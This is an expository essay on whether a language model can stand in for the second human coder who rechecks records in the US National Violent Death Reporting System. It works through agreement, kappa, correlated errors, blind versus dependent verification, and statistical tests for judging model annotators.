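# When a Language Model Can Replace the Second Human Check on Coded Records

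## Second checks in records work and the proposal to give them to a model

Public health and social work agencies keep much of their information in case files, such as police reports, medical notes, and caseworkers' accounts of home visits. To count how many people who died by suicide were about to lose their homes, or how many families in a district had an earlier child protection report, someone has to read each file and enter answers to a fixed list of questions. This person is called an abstractor, each question is a variable, and the written rules for answering are the codebook. Abstractors make mistakes, so agencies have a second person code some of the files again and compare the answers. The US registry of violent deaths requires this for at least one case in twenty.

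In 2025 a group of researchers, mostly at the University of Southern California, suggested that a language model could do some of this second reading. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can read a passage and answer questions about it. Whether it can replace the second person depends a good deal on what that person was there to do.

### From case file to coded record

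The registry is the National Violent Death Reporting System (NVDRS). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) funds and coordinates it, and state health departments collect most of the data. It covers suicides, homicides, deaths caused by police in the line of duty, unintentional firearm deaths, and deaths of undetermined intent. Data collection began in six states in 2003 and now includes all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* (Fowler, Vos and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,093 deaths in the 50 states and the District for 2023, of which 62.4% were suicides. The total represents 91.6% of all such deaths in the country; California, Florida and Texas still supply full records for only some of their counties.

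Each record starts from the death certificate, the coroner's or medical examiner's report, and the police report. A trained abstractor in the state program links them, codes the variables and writes a short account of what happened. The number of variables depends on what one counts. CDC's *Supporting Statement* (2025), a filing with the federal Office of Management and Budget, gives an average of 250 data elements per incident and a maximum of 600 when every optional module is in use. CDC's *NVDRS Coroner and Medical Examiner Fact Sheet* gives more than 700 for the system as a whole.

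Some of these, such as the victim's age, are close to copying. The circumstance variables, which record what was going on in the person's life, take judgment. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* (Forsberg, Sheats and colleagues, 2025), the report on 2022 deaths, gives their definitions. "Current depressed mood" applies if the victim, or someone else, perceived the victim to be feeling depressed at the time. "Current diagnosed mental health problem" requires a disorder from the standard psychiatric manual and excludes alcohol or drug dependence, which has its own variables. Suppose a man's brother told police that he had been low for weeks, and nobody mentioned a diagnosis. The correct coding is yes for the mood and no for the mental health problem, but a tired abstractor might easily enter yes for both.

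The abstractor codes a circumstance as present if either the coroner's report or the police report indicates it. If the file has no information about circumstances, as in Forsberg and colleagues' example of a body found in the woods with no other details, the abstractor endorses none, and CDC leaves the death out of the denominator when it calculates percentages.

The abstractor also writes two narratives, one from the coroner's or medical examiner's record and one from the police report. They summarize the incident and include details that no variable captures. Reviewers can also check the coding of key variables against these narratives, which are the text the language model would later read.

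A record passes several checks before a second person looks at it. The data entry software applies automated validation rules. Before finalizing the data, CDC looks for inconsistencies and duplicates and asks the state program to respond or make corrections. These checks are good at catching contradictions, but they miss wrong answers that are plausible. If a coder overlooks an eviction notice mentioned on page nine of a police report, for example, someone has to reread the file to find the error.

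### What the second reader is for

CDC requires every program to recode at least 5% of its cases each year using multiple abstractors. Registries call this reabstraction, and people who label text for research call it double annotation. The first and second abstractors work from the same rules. CDC's *National Violent Death Reporting System Web Coding Manual* (2021), an earlier edition of the codebook now at version 6.1, lists both first-time data entry and reabstraction among its purposes.

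Recoding a random 5% of cases is close to useless for correcting records, the obvious purpose of a second reading, because it reaches only about 5% of the mistakes. If every program does only the minimum, about 3,600 of the 72,093 deaths get a second reading and some 68,500 do not. In its *National Violent Death Reporting System (NVDRS) Implementation Manual* (2014), a guide for states setting up a program, CDC called verifying every incident logistically infeasible and told states to rely on rigorous training and continuing assessment.

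A small sample can be used to measure coding consistency. The same manual recommends having several abstractors code the same set of cases, which shows how consistently different people apply the rules. It also recommends that abstractors recode a small random sample of their own earlier cases, which shows how consistent each person is over time. Because the results describe the coding process, they are also evidence about the 95% of records that nobody recoded, provided that the sample is random and the second reader has not seen the first reader's answers.

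A second reading also exposes bad rules. When two trained people code the same file with the same codebook and get different answers, the codebook may be at fault. CDC warned in 2014 that different definitions for the same data element compromise the system, especially for circumstances, where coders make many qualitative judgments, and it urged states to discuss abstractions as a group. In the 2025 filing, CDC revised its rules so that anywhere on school property counts as the school, and abstractors now code a fatal injury in a school parking lot under school rather than parking lot. Another revision ends the automatic coding of deaths at the hands of police as justifiable self-defense. CDC does not say what prompted either change, but comparing two abstractors' answers would expose a gap like the one about parking lots.

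A substitute can be good at one of these jobs and bad at the others. A model that checks every record might easily correct more errors than a person who checks a 5% sample, simply because it covers more records. But it would not measure how consistent the abstractors are with each other. If the model and the abstractors often disagree on a variable, the abstractors may be inconsistent or the model may be misreading the records, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which. The model could help find unclear rules, since a cluster of disagreements on one variable might point to vague wording, but a person would still have to review them to decide whether the rule is vague or the model misapplied a clear one.

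### Agreement, kappa and error rates

Claims that a model is good enough to check records rest on a few simple measures, which are easiest to see in a table. The example here uses 100 suicides and the variable for whether the person had recently disclosed suicidal intent to someone. Forsberg and colleagues report this for 19.9% of the 2022 suicides with known circumstances, so the example assumes that the abstractor recorded "yes" for 20 of the 100. The abstractor's existing answer for each record is the prior label. The model's answers are invented.

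| | Prior label yes | Prior label no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model yes | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Model no | 8 | 74 | 82 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Agreement is the share of records on which the two labels match, here (12 + 74) / 100, or 86%. Much of that would be expected by chance. Two coders who answered yes at random on 18% and 20% of records, without opening a file, would still match on 69.2% of them (0.18 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.80).

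Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.86 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or about 0.55. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The true and false positive rates show which way the model errs, which agreement and kappa do not. The true positive rate is the share of prior yes labels to which the model also answers yes, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of prior no labels to which the model answers yes, here 6 out of 80, or 7.5%. So a model with 86% agreement can miss 8 of the 20 disclosures. A model that answered no to everything would get 80% agreement on this table, with a kappa and a true positive rate of 0.

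These rates treat the prior label as true. If the abstractor was wrong about some of those eight disclosures, the model was right about them. Measuring how often the model is correct requires an expert reference label, which is an answer from someone with professional knowledge of the subject who has seen neither the abstractor's label nor the model's.

### The peer-validator proposal

The proposal to use a model comes from Ranjit, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants*. They took 50 yes-or-no variables from the NVDRS, 36 on circumstances and 14 on crises close to the time of death, each present in at least 300 cases. For each variable, they gave the model the codebook's instructions and definitions, followed by the two narratives. The model wrote out its reasoning and then a label. It had no training on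 the registry's data and no worked examples. Because the records are sensitive, the researchers used open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran them on their own machines.

They tested five models on 500 narratives per variable, half with a prior label of yes and half with no. The best, Meta's Llama-3-70B, matched the abstractors 85% of the time on average, and the other four matched them between 71% and 79% of the time. Because the prior labels were evenly split, chance agreement is 50% however often the model answers yes, so the 85% average converts to a kappa of 0.70, a figure they don't present. Agreement varied widely by variable and was high for firearm variables and low for mental health. On a random sample of 1,000 narratives, where yes answers are much rarer, the best model's average was 82%.

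The researchers argue that because the model agrees with abstractors fairly often and only about 5% of annotations get a second human reader, the model can serve as "a peer validator in the absence of additional human verification". They add that its written reasoning sometimes included relevant context that an abstractor might overlook in a long narrative. They also report that an expert's blind review found more faulty labels where the model and abstractor disagreed than where they agreed.

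This case is reasonable, and more modest than the phrase "peer validator" might suggest. Ranjit and colleagues advise against relying on the model for low-agreement variables, particularly those on mental health. They want models to flag uncertain answers or decline to answer, and they explicitly do not advocate replacing human annotators with models.

The 5% is CDC's minimum, so it does not tell us how many cases the state programs actually recode. A more important problem with the argument is that a human who reabstracts a case goes back to the source documents, while the model got only the narratives, which the abstractor wrote. If the abstractor missed an eviction notice in those documents, the eviction is probably absent from both the coded variable and the narrative, and the model will also find no eviction. Ranjit and colleagues tested an automated version of a check that the narratives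 already existed to support, in which the coded answers are compared with the written summary. This check can find records that contradict themselves, but it is unlikely to catch an error that appears in both the codes and the narrative.

The study used Llama-3-70B, which came out in 2024. Current models are much stronger and might well read the narratives better, but they would still have only the narratives to read. The study also leaves out most of the registry, because the researchers had no access to the toxicology reports and death certificates that the omitted variables depend on.

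### Adding a check, replacing the checker, replacing the coder

Using a model for second checks can mean any of three arrangements, and evidence for one does not apply to the others.

The mildest option, which Ranjit and colleagues propose, is to add a model check to records that had none. The abstractor's label stands unless a person changes it. The agency only needs to show that following up the disagreements finds enough real errors to justify the effort, without leading staff to change correct labels. But if their 82% on random narratives held across all 50 variables for every case, the model would contradict the abstractor about nine times per record (50 × 0.18). An agency short of second readers could not follow up that many disagreements, so in practice it would have to pick a few variables.

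If the model replaces the second person, the 5% sample goes to the model, and the agency loses the comparison between two humans, a fresh look at the source documents, and the conversation about what a rule means. It would have to show that the model does those jobs or that someone else still does them. Average agreement with prior labels is not evidence of either. The NVDRS requirement also specifies multiple abstractors, and on a plain reading a model is not an abstractor. Replacing the second person is easy to confuse with adding a check because the same model runs the same prompt and produces the same list of disagreements in both cases. The only difference is whether a person still recodes the sample.

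If the model replaces the first person, it codes the file and a human at most reviews the result. The 85% figure does not support this, because the abstractor whom the agency would remove wrote the text used in the test. A fair trial would have to start from the police and coroner's files.

Using a model as first coder is easier to defend when it doesn't displace a human coder, and the same paper contains an example. The NVDRS has no variable for contact with lawyers, so abstractors were not already coding it. Ranjit and colleagues had the model label about 756,000 narratives for such contact and found evidence of it in 12.7%. Because there were no existing labels to compare with the model's, a suicide prevention expert and two trained annotators labeled a test set of 634 narratives by hand, which took three months.

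## What agreement between a model and an earlier label proves

Ranjit and colleagues report an 85% match between two sets of labels. But someone running a registry wants to know how likely it is that a person was being evicted when the abstractor and the model both enter "no" for eviction. That depends on how often each of them is wrong, and on how often they are both wrong about the same record.

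### How often a matching label is wrong

Take a yes-or-no variable. Call the abstractor's error rate e_h and the model's e_m, and suppose that their errors are independent, so that the model is no more likely to be wrong on a record the abstractor got wrong than on any other. Both are then wrong on e_h × e_m of the records, and both are right on (1 − e_h) × (1 − e_m). With only two possible answers, two wrong labels always match, so agreement includes both groups. The share of matching labels that are wrong is

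(e_h × e_m) / (e_h × e_m + (1 − e_h) × (1 − e_m))

Suppose the abstractor is wrong on 10% of records and the model on 15%. In 1,000 records, both are right on 765 and both are wrong on 15. They agree on 780, or 78%, and 1.9% of those matching labels are wrong. Any given label had a 10% chance of being wrong before the check, so a match cuts the risk by a factor of about five. The model is therefore a good check even though it is less accurate than the abstractor.

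The model's errors may not be independent of the abstractor's. If both error rates stay the same but the model repeats half of the abstractor's 100 mistakes, agreement rises to 85%, and the share of matching labels that are wrong rises threefold, to 5.9%. The last column of the table shows the extreme case, in which the model repeats every one of the abstractor's mistakes and adds some of its own.

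| Per 1,000 records | Independent errors | Model repeats half of the abstractor's errors | Model repeats all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 800 | 850 |
| Only the abstractor wrong | 85 | 50 | 0 |
| Only the model wrong | 135 | 100 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Agreement | 78% | 85% | 95% |
| Matching labels that are wrong | 1.9% | 5.9% | 10.5% |

Agreement rises from left to right across the columns, but the check gets worse. The independent model disagrees with 85 of the abstractor's 100 mistakes, and the model in the last column disagrees with none. An agency that chose among the three by agreement would choose that last model, even though a label it confirms is slightly more likely to be wrong than a label picked at random.

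For two models judging the same claims, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between the errors is ρ, both are wrong on

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

of the cases. The overlap can never exceed the smaller error rate, but below that limit it has plenty of room. With error rates of 10% and 5%, it runs from 0.5% if the errors are independent to 5% if the more accurate model's mistakes are all shared.

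The formula gives a correlation of about 0.33 for the middle column of the table. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations between roughly 0.25 and 0.42 among 15 open-weight models, depending on the pairing and the method, so 0.33 is ordinary for two models. The correlation between a model and an abstractor may be higher or lower.

### What 85% agreement rules out

If a model and an earlier label agree on 85% of records for a yes-or-no variable, exactly one of them is wrong on each of the remaining 15%. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 15% and differ by at most 15 percentage points. We can't infer from the agreement rate which one is wrong on the records where they disagree, or how often both are wrong on the records where they agree.

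The model and the abstractor would agree on 85% of records if one were perfect and the other erred on 15%. They would also agree on about 85% if each erred independently on about 8%, and fewer than 1% of their matching labels would then be wrong. If each erred on 20% and they shared most of their mistakes, they could still agree on 85%, but almost 15% of their matching labels would be wrong.

Evaluations usually treat the human label as correct and count every mismatch as a model error. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined all 46 records from a set of arguments about the minimum wage on which its two best models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, had differed from the annotators. Many of the mismatches turned out to be annotator errors, and in a few cases both the model and the annotators were wrong. Rescored accordingly, GPT-4o would have reached 91% accuracy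 and o3-mini 87.5%.

The researchers called that conclusion premature because nobody had reread the records on which the models and the annotators agreed. They were right to be careful. Rereading only the disagreements can raise a model's score but not lower it, since any error the model shares with the annotators still counts as a correct answer.

### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious source of shared errors is the text. If abstractors miss 40 evictions in the police reports, they will leave them out of both the labels and the narratives, and a model that reads every narrative perfectly will agree with all 40 wrong labels.

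The same thing can happen one step earlier, in the police report itself. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) gives the example of a dentist who writes "brain surgeon" as their occupation on a questionnaire. A coder who enters the code for brain surgeon has coded correctly, and other coders would agree, however many were asked. Similarly, if the police never asked the family about money, rereading the police report will not uncover the debts.

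Coders can also agree because they apply the same wrong rule. Lyberg repeats an example from death certificate coding in which one instruction assigns code 111 to a certain diagnosis, and a later one changes the code to 123 if another diagnosis is also present. If two of three coders stop at the first instruction, they agree on 111 and outvote the one who read on. A model working from a shortened or outdated codebook that omits the later instruction would also assign 111.

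This kind of error is probably not rare. When Statistics Sweden traced the causes of wrong industry codes in its labor force survey, it could attribute only about 24% of them entirely to the coder. Most came from the classification or the aids coders used to apply it. A second coder with the same aids is likely to make mistakes in the same places.

Training a model on the labels that it will later check is even riskier. *Uncovering Misattributed Suicide Causes through Annotation Inconsistency Detection in Death Investigation Notes* (2024) warns that, without peer verification, coding in the violent-death registry can differ between states and even within one. If abstractors in one state habitually leave a variable at "no", a model trained on their records will learn to do the same and then agree with their labels.

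Ranjit and colleagues did not train their model on registry labels, but a prompt can produce the same habits. In another experiment, they had the model write its own instructions for 12 existing variables, starting from each variable's name and revising after feedback on its wrong answers. Agreement with the abstractors was 80% using these instructions and 75% using the official codebook. If an answer counted as wrong whenever it differed from the abstractor's, some of the gain may come from imitating abstractors rather than reading the narratives better.

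The easiest way to create shared errors is to show the checker the first answer.

### Checking with and without sight of the first code

Statistical agencies studied this with human coders decades ago. Lyberg defines dependent verification as a check in which the verifier sees the first coder's code and decides whether to keep it. In independent verification, the second coder works from the original material without seeing the first code, and the results are compared using a matching rule.

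Verifiers who see the first code tend to leave it unchanged. Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that this kind of check, called dependent verification, misses half of all wrong codes. In one sample from its 1965 census, dependent verification removed 53% of the errors on an easy variable, a person's relationship to the head of the household. It removed 34% of the errors on industry, which had a three-digit code and an error rate of almost 15%.

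The most detailed test comes from the US National Center for Health Statistics, which codes the causes of death on death certificates. *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) used 8,973 certificates that had already gone through normal coding. A verifier recoded each certificate while able to see the first coder's work, and an expert coded each one blind. The expert's codes, after some corrections, were treated as correct. By that standard, the first coders had made 1,180 errors. The verifiers found 811 of these and missed 369, or 31%. They also marked 357 correct codes as wrong.

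These two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out, so the verifiers' estimate of the error rate, 4.24%, was almost identical to the best estimate of 4.27%, even though they misjudged many individual records. These verifiers also had reason to be careful, because they knew that researchers would go over their work. Harris and French report that other studies found that dependent verifiers missed between 30% and 70% of errors.

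Experts also leaned toward earlier codes when they could see them. The same six experts worked sometimes blind and sometimes with two earlier coders' answers visible. After Harris and French removed clearly mistaken charges, the experts put the first coders' error rate at 4.27% when working blind and 3.60% when they could see earlier codes.

Showing a model the abstractor's label and asking whether it is correct is a dependent check. These figures describe people, and a model might be more or less easily swayed by the label, but there is little reason to take that risk. Independent verification was expensive for the agencies of the 1970s, which had to mask codes or copy out forms so that the second coder could not see the first answer. With a model, an agency only has to leave the label out of the prompt.

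Ranjit and colleagues did not show their model the earlier label, so it coded independently in Lyberg's sense, except that it worked from a narrative the abstractor had written.

### When a blind expert is the judge

All of this suggests that higher agreement may not mean better coding. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether it does. Three trained people and five language models coded 2,560 messages that schoolteachers had sent to an AI platform, using a 72-item codebook that allowed several codes or none per message. An education researcher with teaching experience, who had not taken part in the coding, then compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them.

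Liu and colleagues measured overlap in the usual way, dividing the number of codes that two coders both assigned to a message by the number that either assigned. Pairs of humans averaged 0.52 and human-model pairs averaged 0.30, so the models did much worse if the human coders are taken as the standard.

In the 515 comparisons between a human and a model that produced a clear preference, the expert chose the human's codes 265 times (51.5%) and the model's 250 times (48.5%), a difference well within chance. On some items, the expert tended to reject readings that the human coders shared. For skills in English language arts, where human coders overlapped at 0.48, the expert endorsed the code in 61% of the disputed cases in which a model had applied it, but in only 30% of those in which a human had. On other items, the expert strongly favored the human coders. For teaching materials tiered by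 student level, the expert endorsed the code in 27% of the disputed cases in which a model had applied it and 86% of those in which a human had.

In this study, agreement with the human coders separated the stronger models from the weaker ones reasonably well, but it was misleading about how the models compared with people. The three models that overlapped most with the coders (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) won between 49% and 59% of their clear comparisons with people. The two that overlapped least, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, won 37% and 40%.

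It is hard to judge how far this carries over to death records. The study used one expert and one codebook, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have sided with the human coders. The results for individual items rest on a median of 18 disputed pairs each. The expert judged cases in which the coders differed, so the study shows that a consensus among trained people can be wrong, but it does not measure how often a label shared by a human and a model is wrong.

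### Asking the same question again

An agency might try to strengthen the weak evidence from one match by running the model several times or adding a second model. Running the same model again adds very little, because a model that misreads a record once will usually misread it again. Ranjit and colleagues ran theirs three times with different randomness settings, and it gave identical answers 99% of the time.

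Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) worked out the mathematics of this problem in *JABER*. JABER is a procedure for checking a label that someone has already assigned. It can accept the label, ask another judge whether the label is right ("inspect"), obtain a fresh label and compare the two ("relabel"), send the case to arbitration, or leave it unresolved. It is distinctive in tracking two uncertainties together, whether the label is correct and whether some bias is pushing the judges toward it. Even after a run of approvals, it allows for the possibility that the label is wrong and the judges share a bias.

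Suppose an unbiased judge would approve 73% of correct labels and 27% of wrong ones, but a bias shared by all the judges raises approval of wrong labels to 73%. A checker who starts at even odds and treats each approval as independent evidence will be about 95% sure that the label is correct after three approvals in a row. Yang and colleagues prove that if the bias outweighs the judges' ability to tell right from wrong, such a checker's confidence in a wrong label approaches certainty as inspections continue.

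JABER's confidence levels off instead, because in this example a wrong label with the bias looks exactly like a correct label without it, and more inspections cannot tell them apart. If the label starts out 90% likely to be correct and the bias has a 20% chance of being active, confidence settles at about 97%. Only a different kind of evidence can change it further, such as a new label from a source that the bias affects differently.

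In simulations with a heavy penalty for wrong labels, two possible biases and even starting odds, JABER accepted a wrong label in 4.5% of cases, compared with 15.2% for a method that ignored shared bias. It improved less on a version that tracked correctness and bias separately, reducing expected losses by an average of 4.65%. The simulated data came from JABER's own equations, and the strength of each bias was known in advance. A state health department doesn't know how strong the biases are for its variables, so the proof is probably more useful to it than the procedure.

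Adding a second model helps less when both models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the benchmark questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so using better models may not fix this.

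Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors, from 0.36 to 0.26 in a version of the test that used the models' internal activity. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because much of the overlap came from each model being wrong fairly often.

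They also devised a test that doesn't require an answer key. Each model judges a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the test can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as those of two models that are right.

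### When a match is good evidence

The case for trusting agreement is still strong, and the best evidence for it comes from the same death certificate coding. Harris reports in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* that a code was correct 98.5% of the time when three people independently chose it, but slightly less than 80% of the time when only two of the three did. Lyberg cites 1977 tests of occupation coding in which an expert reviewed the codes that coders had agreed on and found 0.7% to 1.8% of them wrong.

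Even these coders shared more errors than independence would predict. In Harris and French's study, an expert recoded every certificate and judged 4.11% of the first coders' codes to be wrong. The rate was 3.05% when counting only errors on codes where the first coder and an independent second coder had disagreed. The gap implies that the expert considered a little over 1% of the codes that the two had agreed on to be wrong, though the expert was sometimes mistaken. If both coders had erred independently about 4% of the time on a yes-or-no variable, the figure would have been about 0.2%. Someone who reviewed only the disagreements would have missed about a quarter of the errors. Because a human second check also misses shared errors, it would be unfair to require a model to catch them all.

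Agreement is likely to be less reliable on yes-or-no variables, because two people who are both wrong always give the same wrong answer. A cause of death can take many codes, so two people who make unrelated mistakes will rarely choose the same wrong one. On six of the registry's low-agreement variables, the expert in Ranjit and colleagues' study, reading blind, disagreed with 13% of the labels that the model and the abstractor shared, far more than 1% or 2%.

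Agreement between a model and an earlier label is most useful as evidence against slips. An abstractor might write in the narrative that a man had received an eviction notice, then enter "no" for eviction. Nothing in particular would lead a model to repeat that mistake, so if the model reads the narrative and also answers "no", such a slip is unlikely. A match is much weaker evidence against a misread rule, because the model may misread it the same way, and it is almost no evidence against an eviction that the narrative omits. The value of a match therefore depends on which mistakes abstractors actually make on that variable. Finding that out requires going back to the files, including those where the model and the label agreed.

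## Testing the model against earlier labels, one variable at a time

The least expensive way to test a model is to compare its output with labels that an agency already has. This can't reveal errors that the model shares with the abstractors, but it quickly shows which variables the model handles badly and whether the model tends to miss circumstances or to find them where abstractors did not. Ranjit and colleagues ran this test on 50 variables, and the results vary so much across variables that the 85% average is a poor guide to any of them.

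### The spread behind the average

The table shows the results for Llama-3-70B, the best of the five models on average, on eight of the variables. These results are from the balanced test sets, which have 250 prior "yes" labels and 250 prior "no" labels for each variable.

| Variable | Agreement | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentionally pulled the trigger | 97.8% | 98.4% | 2.8% |
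| School problem | 92.6% | 99.6% | 14.4% |
| Depressed mood | 73.2% | 50.8% | 4.4% |
| Mental health problem | 67.2% | 35.2% | 0.8% |
| Family stressor | 66.2% | 59.2% | 26.8% |
| History of suicidal thoughts | 62.8% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Other relationship problem | 62.4% | 96.4% | 71.6% |
| Circumstances known | 61.4% | 23.2% | 0.4% |

Low agreement can come from too few yes answers or too many. On mental health problem, the model seldom answered yes. It matched only 35% of the abstractors' yes labels but contradicted almost none of their no labels. On other relationship problem, it answered yes for nearly every narrative, including 72% of those the abstractors had labeled no. An agency using this model as a check would get long lists of supposedly wrong yes labels for the mental health variable and supposedly missed cases for the relationship variable.

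The model's worst result in the table is for the variable that records whether any circumstances of the death are known. The model answered no for 77% of the deaths that abstractors had labeled yes. CDC excludes deaths without known circumstances from its percentages, so using the model's answers would change the denominator for every other circumstance.

Ranjit and colleagues attribute the spread to wording. An accidental trigger pull is observable, and the narrative usually mentions it outright, but a mood or a history of suicidal thoughts may come up only indirectly. They write that the model missed more than 70% of the yes labels on the mental health variables, but their table shows this only for history of suicidal thoughts. For depressed mood, the model missed 49%.

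Llama-3-70B had the best average but was not the best on every variable. All four smaller models scored higher on whether circumstances were known. Llama-3-8B, from the same family, agreed with abstractors 69% to 77% of the time, compared with 57% to 66% for Llama-3-70B (95% confidence intervals). An agency could reasonably use different models for different variables.

### Two patterns in the model's mistakes

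To find out what was going wrong, the researchers read the model's written reasoning for 100 of its answers on the variables depressed mood and mental health problem. In half, the abstractor had entered yes and the model had answered no, and in the other half it was the reverse.

In 88% of the cases the model missed, the relevant evidence was in only one of the two narratives. For example, the police narrative might mention that a woman had bipolar disorder when the coroner's narrative doesn't. Under the registry's rules one report is enough, but the model may have treated the lack of any mention in the other as a reason to answer no. If so, an easy remedy to try is to ask about each narrative separately and record yes if either answer is yes. But Ranjit and colleagues don't report how often the evidence was in only one narrative when the model answered correctly. If that also happened about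 88% of the time, having the evidence in only one narrative wouldn't explain the misses.

In 70% of the cases where only the model answered yes, it cited things like financial stress, substance use or conflict with other people as evidence of a mental health problem. The codebook does not allow this because it requires a diagnosis.

This second percentage is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The researchers say they sampled 25 false positives for each variable from the balanced test sets. But each variable had 250 "no" labels, so the false positive rates in their table imply only 2 false positives for mental health problem and 11 for depressed mood. The pattern is believable, and anyone writing a prompt should warn the model against it, but the 70% may not describe the test in the table.

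### What happens at real prevalence

School problem looks like a success at 92.6%. But half of the narratives in its test set had a prior label of yes, and in a registry that covers adults of all ages, few suicides will involve trouble at school. Agreement depends on prevalence, the share of records on which the circumstance is coded as present. If p is the prevalence, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

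agreement = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

share of the model's yes answers that match a prior yes = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Ranjit and colleagues don't do this calculation or give the prevalence of school problem, so suppose that it is 1%. Then out of 10,000 deaths, 100 have a prior label of yes and 9,900 have a prior label of no. The model labels nearly all of the 100 as yes, but also about 1,426 of the 9,900. Agreement falls to about 86%, and only 6.5% of the model's yes labels match a prior yes. Kappa is about 0.11, not much better than chance. A program that labeled every record no would agree with the abstractors on 99% of them.

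The same formulas give the following for four of the variables. The 10% and 1% are assumptions for comparison, not the real prevalences.

| Variable | Agreement, balanced | Agreement at 10% | Agreement at 1% | Yes answers that match, at 10% | Yes answers that match, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentionally pulled the trigger | 97.8% | 97.3% | 97.2% | 80% | 26% |
| School problem | 92.6% | 87.0% | 85.7% | 43% | 6.5% |
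| Mental health problem | 67.2% | 92.8% | 98.6% | 83% | 31% |
| Other relationship problem | 62.4% | 35.2% | 29.1% | 13% | 1.3% |

On balanced data, agreement is 25 percentage points higher for school problem than for mental health problem, but at a prevalence of 10% it is almost 6 points lower. When most labels are no, agreement depends almost entirely on how rarely the model codes a record yes where the earlier label is no. The model hardly ever does that for mental health problem, though it still misses about two-thirds of the records that have one.

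It does suggest that the model could be useful in one direction only. The model usually outputs no when the abstractor recorded a mental health problem, so that disagreement means very little. It rarely outputs yes when the abstractor entered no, so those records may be worth checking. Ranjit and colleagues' advice not to rely on the model for mental health variables is sensible for a check that runs in both directions. A check that uses only the model's yes answers might prove reliable if properly tested, but their data are too limited to show whether it would. The 0.8% false positive rate comes from 2 narratives out of 250, so the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 3%. At 3%, with a prevalence of 10%, the share of yes answers that match the abstractor's would drop from 83% to 57%.

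On the random sample of 1,000 narratives, which reflects real prevalence, Llama-3-70B scored 82% and Qwen2.5-14B 81%, but Mistral-7B fell to 67%, Qwen2.5-7B to 56% and Llama-3-8B to 54%. On balanced data, those last three had been within two points of each other. They probably diverged because some of the small models answer yes far too often, which lowers scores much more when nearly all the labels are no.

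Most of the registry's circumstances are rare, so the average variable is probably present in fewer than 18% of cases. If so, a program that always answered no would have scored above 82% and beaten all five models.

The "no" labels are also ambiguous. Parker (2025), in *Supervised Natural Language Processing Classification of Violent Death Narratives*, points out that many registry fields use a single code for "no", "not available" and "unknown". Agreement on "no" therefore means only that neither the abstractor nor the model found evidence. For this reason, Parker avoided such fields and built test variables, such as whether a police officer fired the shot, from other fields.

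### Comparing the model with the person it would replace

Suppose an agency has done all this and finds that, at real prevalence, a model agrees with its abstractors on 90% of records for some variable, with a kappa of 0.6. No level of agreement is good enough in itself, so the result has to be judged against how well two abstractors agree with each other. If they also reach a kappa of 0.6 on that variable, the model may be as good as a second person, but if they reach 0.9, it clearly isn't.

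Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this comparison into a statistical test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three people who have labeled the same records, usually 50 to 100 of them.

Suppose three abstractors, Ana, Ben and Carla, each code the same 100 records. For each record, the test compares Ana's label and the model's label with the two from Ben and Carla. Whichever matches more of those two gets a point, and both get a point if they tie. If they tie on 80 records, the model does better on 8 and Ana does better on 12, then the model scores 88% and Ana scores 92%.

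The model can score lower than Ana and still pass this comparison, because it is much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues subtract a margin from the human score, which is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.2 for experts. Abstractors are trained workers, so 0.15 seems right, and the model has to beat 77%. A t-test checks whether its lead over that figure is too large to be luck, and in this example it is (p is about 0.008). The test is then repeated with Ben and Carla set aside in turn, with a correction for making three comparisons. The model passes overall if it beats the reduced score for at least half of the people, which here means two of the three.

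Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied within datasets. For photographs of skin lesions, every model they tried passed on color features, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. An overall pass would have hidden this variation, just as the 85% average does for the registry.

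The margin is a serious problem when a circumstance is rare, because a model that never detects it can pass. Suppose that a circumstance is present in 10 of 100 records and three experts code all of them correctly. On 90 records, a model that always answers no does as well as whichever expert is set aside, and on the other 10 it does worse, so it scores 90% and the expert scores 100%. With the 0.2 margin for experts, the model only needs to beat 80%, so it passes easily. Calderon and colleagues found the same flaw in a dataset where 89% of the items had the top score, and a model that always gave that score would have passed. They correct this by weighting the records so that each label counts equally. The always-no model in the example then scores 50% against the expert's 100% and fails. This correction should be compulsory for registry variables.

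They also describe a variant for when only one expert is available, which tests whether the model or an ordinary annotator comes closer to the expert's labels. This version may suit a registry best, because an agency could have one expert label a test set and use its own abstractors as the ordinary annotators. Each abstractor would still have to code at least 30 test records for the t-test to work properly.

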